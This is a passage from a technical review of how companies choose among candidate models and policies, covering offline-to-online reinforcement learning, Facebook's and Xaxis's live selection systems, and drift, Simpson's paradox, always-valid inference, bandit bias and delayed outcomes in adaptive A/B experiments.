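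A longer study followed in July, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* by Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026). It covers more tasks and allows a million live steps, divided into 200 rounds. In each round, one candidate gets 4,000 steps of training and 1,000 steps of measurement. After every candidate has had a first turn, the method fits a straight line to each one's latest results and extends the line a few rounds ahead. It then picks the candidate $i$ with the smallest value of

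$$\frac{v^* - \tilde v_i}{\tilde s_i},$$

where $v^*$ is the best result so far, $\tilde v_i$ the forecast for the candidate and $\tilde s_i$ the uncertainty of that forecast. This is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate must exceed its forecast to match the record. If the record is 80, a candidate with a forecast of 70 and an uncertainty of 5 needs two, while one with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 15 needs only 1.3. The less promising candidate gets the next round because it has a better chance of setting a new record.

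Taking such risks makes sense because the team keeps the best version it has seen, so a failed round wastes only the steps it used. The best choice also depends on how many rounds are left. Bozkurt and colleagues give an example with three rounds and two training procedures. The safer procedure produces a model worth 1 with probability 0.9, and the riskier one produces a model worth 2 or 3, each with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the model is worthless. The team does best to start with the riskier procedure. If that fails, it should use the safer one until it has a model worth 1, then return to the riskier one if a round is left.

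In the simulations, the method scored 82.3 on average. Fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate with the whole budget scored 64.3, and dividing the budget equally among all 16 scored 63.1. Without fine-tuning, the best candidate scored 28.6, compared with 79.0 in the earlier study. The team should therefore spend the budget mainly on measuring candidates if some start close to their limit, and mainly on training if all start weak.

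The two studies also use off-policy estimates less than DeepMind did. The May version uses them only to decide the order in which to try candidates, and the July version drops them as too inaccurate. Even an accurate estimate would describe a candidate's value before fine-tuning, not how much it can improve. Neither study uses DeepMind's method as a baseline, so they don't show whether sharing information between similar candidates would have helped. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest adding it.

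The July method has trouble when candidates go a long time without progress before they improve. Its straight-line forecasts then don't distinguish between the candidates, and it may use up the budget switching between them. This happened with a simulated swimmer and a four-legged robot. With 750,000 steps instead of a million, its average fell to 76.6, and on three of the 23 datasets it did worse than fine-tuning a single candidate picked at random.

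## What live systems have reported

Facebook and the advertising company Xaxis have published detailed accounts of how they chose among candidates in live systems. Facebook combined simulated and live results to decide what to test next, while Xaxis ignored offline results and let a bandit algorithm choose among models on live traffic.

### Tuning Facebook's News Feed

*Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes how Facebook tuned the rule that orders posts in its News Feed. Separate models predict whether a user will comment on a post, click on it and so on. The rule combines these predictions into a single score for each post, using weights and some adjustments. Each arm was a different setting of 10 to 20 of these weights and adjustments, while the prediction models stayed the same. The team wanted to maximize one live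 outcome while keeping three to five others within limits.

A live test could require millions of observations, so Facebook also built a simple simulator. It replayed user sessions under a changed ranking rule, used the existing models to predict comments and clicks on the posts the new rule selected, and added up the predictions. This is a version of the direct method in which models already in production predict the rewards.

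To check the simulator, Letham and Bakshy ran batches of 20 settings both in simulation and live. The results were correlated, but the simulated effects were generally too large, and the error grew as settings moved further from the one in use. This is probably because people have limited time and attention. If a new setting shows a user more posts that invite comments, the simulator counts every extra predicted comment, but a real user may stop after two or three.

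These errors would matter even if they left the order of the settings unchanged, because of the limits on other outcomes. A team that accepts a fall of at most 1% in some outcome would reject a setting with a simulated fall of 3%, even if the live fall would be only 0.8%. The size of the error also depended on which weights the team was tuning, so the team had to learn a new correction for each project.

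### A surrogate model with two tasks

Letham and Bakshy learned the correction with a multi-task Gaussian process, a surrogate model that fits several related functions together. One task is the live result of each setting, and the other is its simulated result. The covariance between setting $x$ in task $d$ and setting $x'$ in task $d'$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}[f_d(x), f_{d'}(x')] = B_{d,d'}\,k(x,x').$$

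The kernel $k$ measures how similar two settings are, as in an ordinary Gaussian process. The matrix $B$ contains each task's variance and the covariances between tasks, which the method estimates from the data.

Suppose that live effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across settings, simulated effects have one of 3 points, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance is then $0.8 \times 1 \times 3 = 2.4$. For a setting with a simulated gain of 6%, the model expects a live gain of

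$$\frac{2.4}{9} \times 6\% = 1.6\%,$$

and its uncertainty falls from 1 point to 0.6, ignoring measurement noise. Live results for similar settings then refine the estimate. The model can correct an error that changes gradually from one setting to the next, as Facebook's did, but not one that jumps between nearly identical settings.

Letham and Bakshy tested the predictions on 11 tuning projects with nine outcomes each. Every project had live results for 20 settings and simulated results for 100 others. They left out one live result at a time and predicted it from the rest. A surrogate model fitted only to live results had little better squared error than always guessing the average for most of the 99 outcomes. Adding the simulated results gave useful predictions for most outcomes and did not make the predictions worse for any.

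How much the simulator helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the tasks. Let $\epsilon(n)$ be the expected squared error of an ordinary Gaussian process with $n$ observations. According to a bound that Chai proved in 2009, the error with $n_L$ live and $n_S$ simulated observations is at least

$$\rho^2\,\epsilon(n_L+n_S) + (1-\rho^2)\,\epsilon(n_L).$$

For example, suppose the ordinary model's error is 0.9 with 20 observations and 0.2 with 120. Adding 100 simulated results to 20 live ones can then reduce the error to 0.34 at best if $\rho^2 = 0.8$, but only to 0.84 if $\rho^2 = 0.09$. In Facebook's data, for an outcome with $\rho^2 = 0.8$, 2 live and 90 simulated observations gave better predictions than 18 live observations alone. For an outcome with $\rho^2 = 0.09$, the simulator did not help until there were at least five live observations.

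Letham and Bakshy obtained much of the improvement, and nearly all of it for the weakly correlated outcome, by taking only the kernel from the simulator and fitting everything else to live data. This kernel was better because the simulated results showed which weights mattered and how quickly their effects changed. A simulator can therefore be useful even when its estimates of individual settings are poor.

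### Five live searches

Each search for a better setting combined the two sources as follows:

1. Test 20 settings live and 100 in the simulator, then fit the surrogate model.
2. Choose 30 new settings with high expected improvement over the best live setting that meets the limits.
3. Run these 30 in the simulator and refit the model.
4. Pick 8 to 10 of them by Thompson sampling, test those live, add the results and return to step 2.

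The third step removes settings that looked attractive mainly because the model was uncertain about them, so fewer users see a poor setting.

One search tuned 13 weights and adjustments under three limits. Most of the first 20 settings tested live broke a limit, and none of the others beat the existing hand-tuned setting. After two more rounds, the team had found significantly better settings that met all three limits, using 160 simulated and 40 live tests in total. Four other searches also succeeded with 40 to 50 live tests each.

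Letham and Bakshy plot the gains but do not state their size. They ran no live search without the simulator, so they base their view that these searches would have been impossible without it on the poor predictions made from live data alone. They compared their method with ordinary Gaussian-process optimization only on a synthetic problem.

The simulator also drifted, giving different results when the team ran the same 100 settings on sessions from two separate hours several days apart. The team therefore treated each simulated batch as a separate task and repeated some settings in every batch to measure the shift.

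### From settings to separate models

A company choosing among separately trained models can use the same approach, but it needs another measure of similarity, because a neural network and a decision tree have no weights in common. DeepMind's measure, based on how often two candidates make different decisions, would work.

The larger obstacle is having too few pairs of simulated and live results. Facebook could learn how the two were related because it could easily create 20 settings. A team with three challengers has at most three pairs, plus any from past models. Those older pairs may also be a poor guide to a new kind of model, since the error at Facebook changed from project to project.

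Meta (formerly Facebook) later found that adding more sources of offline data can do harm. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) reports that poor proxies can make the two-task approach worse than using no proxies at all. A proxy is any quick measure that stands in for the outcome of interest, such as a simulated result or the first two days of a test. The problem arises because all tasks share one kernel, so if a weight strongly affects the proxy but hardly affects the long-term outcome, the model learns the wrong notion of similarity.

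Their alternative fits a separate Gaussian process $f_s$ to each proxy and models the long-term outcome as

$$f_L(x) = g(x) + \sum_s w_s f_s(x),$$

where $g$ is another Gaussian process that accounts for what the proxies miss. The method pushes the weights $w_s$ of unhelpful proxies towards zero. If all of them reach zero, only the model of the long-term data remains.

Feng and colleagues run a long live test of some settings alongside a series of short tests of others, and use the long test to learn how early results relate to later ones. They report that this design saved more than 60% of experimentation resources and led to over 30 major launches a year. The launches show that Meta uses the system, but the published comparisons between methods come from simulations.

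### Xaxis and the 15-minute swap

Xaxis bids for advertising space in automated auctions, and each bid depends on a model's prediction of the probability that the user will click. *Online and Scalable Model Selection with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xie, Tashman and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's Automatic Model Selector, whose arms are complete click models. For each 15-minute period, it chooses one model to set all the bids for an advertising campaign.

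The system uses an epsilon-greedy rule in which exploration decreases over time. With $M$ models, the current leader and each of the others have selection probabilities

$$P_{\text{best}} = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{M}, \qquad P_{\text{other}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{M}, \qquad \varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{t}{\alpha}\right).$$

With two models, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 30$ days, the leader gets 75% of the slots at the start. By day 15 it gets 87.5%, or 84 of the 96 slots in a day, and from day 30 it gets all of them. The other model then gets no more slots, although Xaxis retrains every model daily and the ranking could change.

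Xaxis trains the models on logs but doesn't use offline scores to choose among them. Xie and colleagues say this is because the logs may contain only auctions the company won, the market changes quickly, and standard accuracy measures may not match what advertisers pay for.

### Two tests with two models each

Both live tests compared logistic regression models. The offline score was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The live reward was the click rate.

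In one test, a model trained on the last 7 days of data competed with one trained on the last 60. The 7-day model had the higher AUC at first, but the 60-day model overtook it around day 7 and stayed ahead. The live click rates followed a similar pattern, except early in the campaign, when the model with the higher AUC did not have the higher click rate. The system gradually moved traffic to the 60-day model.

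The other test compared a model with about 1,000 features to one with about 7,000, which could learn different patterns for each part of the campaign. The smaller model had a slightly higher AUC and a much higher live click rate. Xie and colleagues present this as a case where offline and live measures do not fully agree, but the measures differed only in the size of the gap between the models. A team choosing by AUC alone would have picked the same model without a live test.

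One possible explanation is that AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions. Doubling every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but could double the bids and so change which auctions the company wins. The click rate is also an incomplete measure of success because it ignores the price of the ads. A model might raise the click rate by causing the company to pay more for the users most likely to click.

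Xie and colleagues conclude that the system was highly effective, but they give no confidence intervals for the click rates. They did not run a parallel campaign with a fixed split between the models, so the tests can't show how many more clicks the bandit algorithm produced than an A/B test would have.

Changes in the market could also have affected the comparison, because a model that shows more of its ads in a good week will have a higher overall click rate than an equally good model that doesn't. Suppose two equally good models both have a click rate of 0.10% in the first week and 0.20% in the second, with a million ads shown each week. If the models split the first week's ads equally and the leader gets 90% of the second week's, the leader gets 2,300 clicks on 1.4 million ads, or 0.16%, and the other model gets 700 clicks on 600,000 ads, or 0.12%.

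Swapping models every 15 minutes exposes both to similar conditions within a day, but a cumulative click rate still mixes days on which the models' shares of traffic differed. Because the selection probabilities are known, inverse propensity scoring could correct for this. Dividing each model's clicks in each week by its share of that week's traffic gives both models 3,000 clicks on 2 million ads, or 0.15%. The correction stops working once $\varepsilon$ reaches zero, because one model then has no traffic to reweight.

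### Whether logs deserve a place in the choice

Facebook and Xaxis both found offline data biased but reached opposite conclusions about it. Their problems were very different. Facebook had an unlimited number of possible settings and could test only 8 to 20 at a time, so it needed a way to choose which ones to test on live traffic. Xaxis had only two models and could give both live traffic from the first day. Logged data could have reduced the exploration Xaxis needed but would not have let it consider more candidates.

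Xaxis also had too few models in each test to learn how AUC relates to click rate. But it can run the same models on many campaigns, and each campaign would provide another pair of offline and live differences. With 50 campaigns, it could check how often the model with the higher AUC also gets the higher click rate, and give that model more of the initial traffic if this happens often enough. Neither company tested its approach against the other's on live traffic, so the size of the candidate pool is the better guide to choosing between them.

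### Offline shortlists with live allocation

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system at Meta that uses both approaches in sequence. A ranking model trained on past A/B tests helped generate and select texts for a promotional email. Thompson sampling then divided 5.1 million recipients among 50 texts in three batches, starting with an equal split. The arms were texts, not prediction models, but the problem of choosing among them is the same.

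The text that the offline model ranked first came 43rd in the live test. Six texts beat the best one written by a person, and none of the six was in the offline top ten. Five of them were in the offline top 30, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the model is good for shortlisting. That evidence is weak, because 30 texts picked at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The task was hard, though, because the 40 AI-written texts had already passed through the same ranking model.

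Lee and colleagues also simulated the live stage using the measured open rates. With 40 texts and 100,000 emails, Thompson sampling and an equal split both always found a text better than the best human-written one. Thompson sampling didn't improve the final choice, but it reduced the average loss per email by about two thirds.

### Gains that shrink on live traffic

Several companies now use AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, to propose large numbers of changes to ranking systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, describe such a system for a shopping search engine. Each candidate first runs in shadow mode, where a reward model predicts the orders that would result. Candidates with a significantly positive result go on to a live test lasting hours, and those that succeed there get one lasting days. Two candidates had the following results:

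| Stage | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted orders in shadow mode | +45.9% | +61.6% |
| Orders in the short live test | +15.5% | +29.8% |
| Orders per daily user in the long live test | +2.7% | +2.2% |

The stages measure slightly different things under different conditions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the first two stages favoured the candidate that came second in the long test. Selection bias probably explains some of the decline.

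The long live test was essential because the shadow stage may have let through many useless candidates. The shadow stage made 454 comparisons across three search problems and promoted 13 candidates. If it used ordinary 95% intervals, about one useless candidate in 40 would pass by chance, which would account for about 11 of the 13. This figure is rough because the system tested many settings repeatedly. In one of the problems, six candidates promoted in the first two rounds produced no significant gain in the long live test. A later round found one that raised orders per user by 3.3%.

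*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at the online marketplace Shopee, where a positive offline score did not guarantee a live gain. Shopee's system searches offline for better settings of a ranking formula, deploys the best one for a few hours and updates its estimate of how offline gains translate into live ones. Early in one experiment, an offline gain of 18.2% accompanied a 3.6% fall in sales. Five rounds later, an offline gain of 41.6% accompanied a 9.2% rise, though that result came from an early-morning period with only about 12,000 impressions. The offline figure measures how strongly expected sales influence the ranking and is not a direct forecast of sales.

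In a second country, sales averaged 2.4% below the control group over the first 11 rounds. Only one of the next 12 rounds improved both sales and advertising revenue. The staff stopped the search and ran an ordinary seven-day A/B test of that round's setting, in which sales per user rose by 4.15%. The separate test was necessary because the best of 12 short rounds could have done well by chance.

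### Choosing the offline score

In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) report that their agents at Meta first tried to improve the prediction of clicks on search suggestions, but better offline scores did not reliably lead to better live results. The score gave too much weight to easy cases in which users were navigating to a page they already knew. The team replaced it with a weighted average, 30% for predicting clicks and 70% for predicting what users did afterwards, because past live results had followed the second measure more closely.

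With the new score, the agents trained 1,097 candidates in 31 days and combined the successful changes into one model. In an A/B test of about a week, this model raised the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. It also made results appear more slowly, which the offline score did not measure. This design used live traffic only to confirm the final choice, so it did not need a bandit algorithm.

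The YouTube agents in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* re-rank the candidates every day, and those that drop out of the top few lose their live traffic. This resembles a bandit algorithm but has no guarantee on regret or on the final choice. For one problem, the system tuned four parameters of the reward that the recommender learns to predict. It used only live results and no offline score, because some rewards are easier to predict than others, so their prediction errors are not comparable. Within two weeks, it found a combination that improved the main metric for that part of the site by 0.21% (95% interval 0.13% to 0.29%). Engineers had spent several months trying to find one by hand without success.

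All these reports were written by people who worked on the systems, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. Even the reports that describe failed rounds end with a significant gain or a launch. The published cases therefore can't show how often such systems fail, or how often companies try a bandit algorithm and return to ordinary A/B tests.

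## Drift, delay and valid conclusions in live experiments

A live test avoids stale logs, but conditions can still change while it runs. If a bandit algorithm is also shifting traffic, as in the Xaxis tests, one model may serve most of its requests on good days and the other on bad days.

### Thompson sampling and a two-day reversal

Thompson sampling, one of the most popular bandit algorithms, serves each model with a probability equal to the current probability that this model is the best. For clicks, the usual version starts by treating every click rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ clicks in $n$ requests, the distribution of a model's click rate is

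$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s),$$

a curve that peaks at $s/n$ and narrows as $n$ grows. A model with few requests has a wide distribution, so it still gets the highest random draw, and with it the next request, from time to time.

Suppose recommenders A and B split 10,000 requests a day, and the algorithm updates its distributions overnight. Users click more on the first day than on the second, whichever model serves them.

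| | Requests, A | Clicks, A | Click rate, A | Requests, B | Clicks, B | Click rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5,000 | 300 | 6.0% | 5,000 | 330 | 6.6% |
| Day 2 | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 9,000 | 396 | 4.4% |
| Both days | 6,000 | 340 | 5.7% | 14,000 | 726 | 5.2% |

After day 1, the probability that B is the better model is about 89%, so Thompson sampling gives it roughly 9,000 of the next day's requests. B's click rate is 10% higher than A's on both days, but its overall click rate is lower because it served most of its requests on day 2, when click rates were lower. The algorithm relies on the overall figures, so on day 3 it sends about 91% of the requests to A, even though B is the better model.

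Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at Amazon, where a marketer used Thompson sampling to compare a new message with the existing one. After day 8, the algorithm sent most of the traffic to the existing message. On day 14, a standard test found no significant difference, because the new message had received too little traffic. The daily figures showed that the new message had done better on most days.

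Fiez and colleagues also examined marketing experiments that split traffic equally at random. Results varied considerably from day to day, but the differences between the arms were much steadier. Under these conditions, comparing the arms within each day is far more reliable than comparing their overall averages.

### What each model would have earned with all the traffic

Fiez and colleagues therefore judge each arm by its cumulative gain, the total reward it would have earned if it had served every request. If day $t$ has $n_t$ requests and arm $i$ has mean reward $\mu_{i,t}$ that day, its cumulative gain after $T$ days is

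$$G_{i,T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t\,\mu_{i,t}.$$

They estimate it by inverse propensity scoring, where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that the arm earned on day $t$ and $p_{i,t}$ its probability of serving a request that day:

$$\hat G_{i,T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}}.$$

In the two-day example, A's estimated gain is $300/0.5 + 40/0.1 = 1{,}000$ clicks and B's is $330/0.5 + 396/0.9 = 1{,}100$. Dividing by 20,000 requests gives click rates of 5.0% and 5.5%, so B is ahead again.

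The correction makes the estimate noisier because each of A's 40 clicks on day 2 counts as ten. A's 1,000 requests from that day account for more than half of the variance of the estimated gap. A team that wants a reliable comparison must therefore also limit how unequal the shares become.

If drift raises or lowers all the models' rewards by the same amount, the team can get a more precise estimate by averaging the daily differences between A and B, with more weight on days when both served many requests. In the example, day 1 gets 74% of the weight. But the difference was 0.6 percentage points on day 1 and 0.4 on day 2, so this method estimates it at 0.55 points instead of the correct two-day average of 0.5.

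### Checking the results before the test ends

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the team looks once, at a sample size it set in advance. Few teams wait that long, because a dashboard shows the latest results at any time and a poor challenger loses money every day. If two models are equally good, a team that checks a two-week test every evening and stops as soon as the difference is significant will declare a winner about 22% of the time instead of 5%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that this false-positive rate reaches 100% if the test can run indefinitely.

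They define a p-value that remains valid under any stopping rule. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models are in fact equal. If $p_n$ is its value after $n$ observations, the requirement is that

$$P(p_\tau \le s) \le s \quad\text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

however the team chooses its stopping time $\tau$. One way to meet the requirement is the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which computes

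$$\Lambda_n = \int \frac{f_\theta(\text{data})}{f_0(\text{data})}\,h(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability of the data if the gap between the models is $\theta$, and $h$ gives more weight to gaps that seem plausible before the experiment. The experimenter concludes that the models differ when $\Lambda_n$ reaches 20, for an error probability of 5%.

The threshold works because, if the models are equal, $\Lambda_n$ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one euro and makes only fair bets. The chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 euros is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. An always-valid interval contains all the gaps that the test has not yet ruled out. Fiez and colleagues use one for the gap in cumulative gain. It extends on either side of the estimate by

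$$C = \sqrt{(\hat V+\rho)\,\ln\frac{\hat V+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^2}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the gap, $\delta$ is the error probability and $\rho$ is a constant chosen in advance. In the two-day example, the estimated gap is 100 clicks. An ordinary 95% interval extends 160 clicks on either side, and a well-tuned always-valid one about 250, so the team should keep testing.

Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, applied a similar method to 2,089 real A/B tests at Adobe. Ordinary tests with repeated checks gave 901 significant results, and the always-valid method also found 593 of these significant. Some of the other 308 were probably false alarms, but it's unclear how many because the always-valid method also misses some real differences. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026)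 used simulations, where the truth is known, and checked results after every ten survey respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the false positive rate of always-valid tests stayed below 5%.

Maharaj and colleagues' method needs two to three times as many observations as a fixed test of the right size to have the same chance of detecting a difference. For A and B, a well-tuned always-valid test has an 80% chance of finding the difference within about 120,000 requests, compared with 60,800 for the fixed test. But the fixed test is that short only because its planners guessed the gap correctly. If they had planned for a gap of 0.25 percentage points, it would take 243,200 requests, about twice as many as the always-valid test. Maharaj and colleagues report a similar twofold advantage for always-valid testing when the guess was badly off.

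### Dropping the losers

Amazon's system combines cumulative gain with always-valid intervals in an algorithm called cumulative gain successive elimination (CGSE):

1. Each day, divide the traffic equally among the remaining arms.
2. At the end of the day, estimate each arm's cumulative gain and the always-valid interval for each gap.
3. Permanently remove any arm whose gain is clearly below another's.
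4. Stop when only one arm is left.

The equal split keeps the weights small, since with $k$ arms no click counts more than $k$ times. It also protects against Simpson's paradox by itself, because the remaining arms have all had equal shares of traffic each day so far.

Fiez and colleagues prove that CGSE keeps the best arm with probability at least $1-\delta$ if that arm's true cumulative gain is at least as high as every other arm's at the end of each day, even if it isn't the best arm every day. If its lead per request also stays above some minimum from some day on, the algorithm eventually removes all the others. The first condition can fail in an ordinary week. CGSE may remove a model on Tuesday night because it was worse on Monday and Tuesday, even if it would be better from Wednesday to Sunday. A cautious team could wait a full week before removing any model.

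In an offline experiment based on a past test, Fiez and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times with 10,000 requests a day. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret but almost never gathered enough evidence to identify the best arm. CGSE identified it faster than any other method, with almost the same regret as Thompson sampling. Splitting requests equally among the arms led to the highest regret. The test suited CGSE because the same arm was best every day.

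Dozens of live experiments split traffic evenly between Thompson sampling and CGSE, with the same marketing content in both halves. In one experiment, CGSE removed arm 1 after two weeks, while Thompson sampling eventually sent it nearly all of its traffic. Between days 22 and 25, results fell for every arm, but arm 1's average hardly changed because Thompson sampling was sending it almost no requests. Arm 1 therefore began to look better than the others and received more traffic. Results then improved for every arm, and arm 1 benefited most because it was now serving the most requests.

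In another experiment, the arms were so similar that CGSE removed none. Thompson sampling sent most of its traffic to the arm with the lowest estimated gain in CGSE's half. This did little harm, as the two halves earned almost the same reward. But midway through the experiment, that arm would have appeared significantly better than the others in a standard test on Thompson sampling's data.

CGSE performed well when some arms were clearly poor. In one case, it removed two of four arms after three days, and by the end the other two had received nearly 90% of the traffic. Thompson sampling sometimes achieved a higher reward. In an experiment with only mild drift, its average was 2.45% higher than CGSE's, but its data did not support any conclusion about which arm was best. These cases show how Thompson sampling can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because Fiez and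 colleagues developed CGSE and chose which experiments to describe.

### Including the day in the model

Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, keep Thompson sampling but add drift to its model of the rewards. In their main example, the mean reward of arm $i$ on weekday $x$ is

$$\theta_{i,x} = \theta_i^{\text{arm}} + \theta_x^{\text{day}} + \theta_{i,x}^{\text{idio}}.$$

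The terms represent the arm's general quality, a day effect shared by all arms, and a remainder specific to that arm on that day. The aim is to find the arm with the highest average over the week. For each request, the algorithm draws a full set of values for $\theta$, averages each arm's values over the seven days, and serves the arm with the highest average. Qin and Russo call this deconfounded Thompson sampling. In the two-day example, it would attribute most of the decline on day 2 to the day, because both arms' click rates fell.

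One simulation covered a week with 700 users, 100 on each day. When users arrived in random order, mixing the weekdays, every algorithm found a good arm. When the days came in their normal order, ordinary Thompson sampling did not collect the data needed to choose well. Deconfounded Thompson sampling, an equal split and an elimination rule all ended with very low simple regret, and deconfounded Thompson sampling lost the least reward during the experiment.

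A version of UCB that made the same correction for the day also failed. On the first day, serving an arm reduces uncertainty only about its reward that day. The arm with the most uncertain weekly average may therefore keep the highest upper bound all day, and UCB then never tries the others. By the end of the week, it has no data on some arms for some days. Thompson sampling avoids this because its random draws keep sending traffic to every arm that might still be best.

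The simulated rewards came from the same distribution the algorithm assumed, so the results show how well it works when the team has described the drift correctly. In practice, the team has to estimate in advance how large each of the three terms is likely to be, and Qin and Russo suggest using past experiments to do this.

### Biased averages without drift

Adaptive allocation biases the models' observed average rewards even if their true rewards never change. Suppose two models each succeed on half of all requests. A team tries each model once and gives the third request to the one that did better, choosing at random if they tie. Each model's observed success rate is then 43.75% on average, instead of 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that a model with a lucky start gets more requests, which tend to bring its average back down towards its true rate,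 while one with an unlucky start gets few further requests, so its average stays too low.

*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the size of the bias for UCB1, the standard version of UCB, and for similar algorithms. If two arms tie for best and their rewards have a variance of 1, the formula gives a bias of 0.095 standard errors after a million requests and 0.078 after a billion, so longer tests hardly help. More exploration reduces the bias, but halving it takes about four times as much regret. The bias is small compared with the effect of drift, which made the difference between the overall click rates wrong by nearly three standard errors in the two-day example.

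The bias can also be positive. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that an arm's average reward in the test may overstate its true mean if the data influence when the test stops. A team that ends a test as soon as the challenger looks good should therefore expect a smaller gain after launch than the test showed.

Inverse propensity scoring removes the bias caused by allocation under Thompson sampling, but not under UCB, which chooses arms deterministically. Another remedy is to assign some requests at random and let the bandit algorithm assign the rest. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) uses such a mixture to obtain always-valid intervals. If the average gap between models drifts but settles at a nonzero value, these intervals eventually exclude zero. With two models and 20% of requests assigned at random, each model's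 probability of being chosen is at least 10%, so no reward is weighted by more than 10.

Methods with guarantees of this kind often give wide intervals. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, instead simulate the whole experiment, including the allocation algorithm, many times to see how far the averages typically differ from the true values. In their tests, this made the intervals up to 50% narrower while still covering the true value as often as intended. The intervals narrowed most for arms that had received little traffic.

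### Outcomes that arrive late

A bank that tests two lending models may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default. It sees approval rates and response times immediately and missed first payments within weeks. These early measures are enough to justify stopping a model that is clearly malfunctioning, but they do not show which model will lead to fewer defaults.

Delay can also mislead an adaptive test if the team counts pending outcomes as failures. Suppose two models both lead to a purchase on 4% of requests, with half of the purchases in the week of the request and half in the week after. Model A serves 8,000 requests in the first week and 2,000 in the second, and model B does the reverse. At the end of the second week, A has 360 purchases and B only 240, because most of B's requests are recent. An algorithm that used these totals would move traffic back to A. The team can avoid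 this error by comparing only requests of the same age, for example by counting purchases within seven days of each request and ignoring requests less than a week old.

*Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback* (Grover, Markov and colleagues, 2018) shows that delay increases the number of trials standard algorithms need, because they must choose further arms before seeing earlier results. Partial results can offset this if the team knows how they relate to the final ones. One of the paper's applications was a search for ways to charge batteries quickly.

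Qin and Russo's theorem separates the cost of delay during the test from its effect on the final choice. If rewards arrive $L$ requests late and conditions are stable, their bounds for $k$ arms are roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{t-L}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{T}}$$

for the expected loss on request $t$ and for the simple regret after $T$ requests. The second bound does not depend on $L$, provided that the team waits for all the outcomes before it chooses. A long delay therefore removes the advantage of adaptive allocation without making the final choice worse. If no outcome arrives before the last request, the algorithm never learns anything during the test. It then simply keeps its initial shares, like a fixed test.

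Many teams can't wait for long-term outcomes and use a proxy. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how well two weeks of data predicted two-month results at Netflix. The tests compared personalization algorithms and had 1,098 arms in total. Launch decisions based on the prediction agreed with those based on the full results about 95% of the time. But the paper's figures imply that only about one arm in ten deserved a launch on the full results, so a rule that launched nothing would have agreed about 90% of the time.

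Of the arms the proxy would have launched, 79% also had a significant gain after two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The proxy found 65% of all the arms with a significant two-month gain, so Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to find as many improvements as with two-month tests. Zhang and colleagues consider this worthwhile because shorter tests leave room for many more of them. The two-month outcome was a daily average that included the first two weeks, which gave the proxy an advantage that a bank would lack.

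A company with many past tests can also use them to choose the proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared launch rules on 123 earlier tests and adopted a new proxy, which it has since computed for 257 tests.

The main danger is a proxy that moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought such reversals were rare, but the exceptions included changes to content quality, which matter greatly for recommenders. For a random group of users, Facebook weakened the parts of its ranking that demote clickbait and similar content. After a month, most measures of these users' activity were higher, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two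 years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

A two-week test would have led to the wrong decision in both cases, whether it used a fixed split or a bandit algorithm. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. A company can still launch on early results if it keeps a small random group of users on the old model and continues to compare the two models.

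### Fixed or adaptive

For two similar models, the case for a fixed A/B test is very strong. In the test of A against B, A serves 30,400 requests, which yields 152 fewer clicks than if B had served them. Even a perfect bandit algorithm could save no more than those 152 clicks. If the chosen model then serves a million requests a month, choosing the wrong one loses 5,000 clicks a month.

Data from a fixed test is also easier to reuse. Because each model's share of traffic never changes, ordinary averages give a fair comparison on any outcome, including complaints, response times and purchases made months later. Drift that affects both models equally cancels out, even if nobody described it in advance. An adaptive test that maximizes clicks may leave too little data on the losing model to show, for example, that it caused fewer complaints.

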